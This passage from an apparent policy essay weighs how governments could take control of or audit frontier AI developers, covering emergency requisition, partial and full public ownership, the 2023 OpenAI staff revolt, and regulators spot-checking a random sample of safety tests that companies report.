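British ministers can requisition property in an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In April 2025 Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the company's blast furnaces. The workers wanted the furnaces to stay open, so they readily helped ministers. A similar law for Google DeepMind would cover its London offices, but Google could keep control of model weights and data centres abroad.

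Proposals for a larger public role vary widely. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Others want a "CERN for AI", an international public laboratory modelled on the European centre for particle physics. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal proposed in 2024 that the US government build and run its own AI alongside private companies, which would give the government an alternative to their systems without taking anyone's property.

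Partial ownership costs less. In 2025 the US government acquired about 10 per cent of Intel, without a board seat. It also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a developer could let officials block the release of a model, though they would still need to know when to do so.

Full ownership of an AI company would give the government its model weights, records and computing contracts, but the staff could leave. OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023, when it used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within five days.

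OpenAI's employees had an unusually good alternative, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the computers they would need. Many also expected to make a lot of money from an upcoming share sale that Altman's dismissal had put at risk. If a government took over every developer in the country and kept paying their staff well, fewer people might leave. Some would also stay out of patriotism, especially in a war. But American courts will not force employees to stay in a job, and some researchers could find work abroad.

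The government could stop the developer's training runs or search its records without help from most of its staff. But developing safer models would require many of the people who built the current ones, so a takeover would leave the state dependent on those employees instead of their company.

Public owners also need someone to check their work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until critics persuaded Congress that the two jobs conflicted. Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned a frontier developer and wanted it to beat China would face the same conflict in regulating its safety.

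### Checking a sample

A regulator may not need to train frontier models or repeat every test if it can check enough of what developers report. Similarly, a tax authority can catch some false returns without keeping every company's books.

A regulator that repeats a random sample of a developer's safety tests is much more likely to detect widespread falsification than a single false result. Suppose a developer reports 20 tests and has falsified 5 of the results, and the regulator can always recognise a false result when it repeats the test. If it repeats two tests, it has about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one false result, and if it repeats five, about an 81 per cent chance. But if the developer has falsified only one result, repeating five tests gives the regulator just a 25 per cent chance of finding it.

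Large fines can make up for some of this weakness. The EU could fine a developer with €40 billion in turnover up to €1.2 billion. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is €300 million, which might outweigh the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early. New York's much smaller maximum would hardly deter the developer even if the regulator always found the false result. Real tests would be harder to check than these, because an AI model can behave differently each time and an honest developer may get a result that the regulator cannot reproduce.

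A modest public laboratory could do this kind of checking. It would need perhaps a few dozen good testers, a few thousand chips at most, and a legal right of access to the developer's weights and records. Britain already has the testers and the chips, and the EU has the legal right.

A sample of reported tests cannot reveal a danger that nobody tested for or an incident the developer has not noticed, such as the Medicare breach in its first weeks. Inspectors could have checked whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents at all, but the company would still have had to do the daily monitoring.
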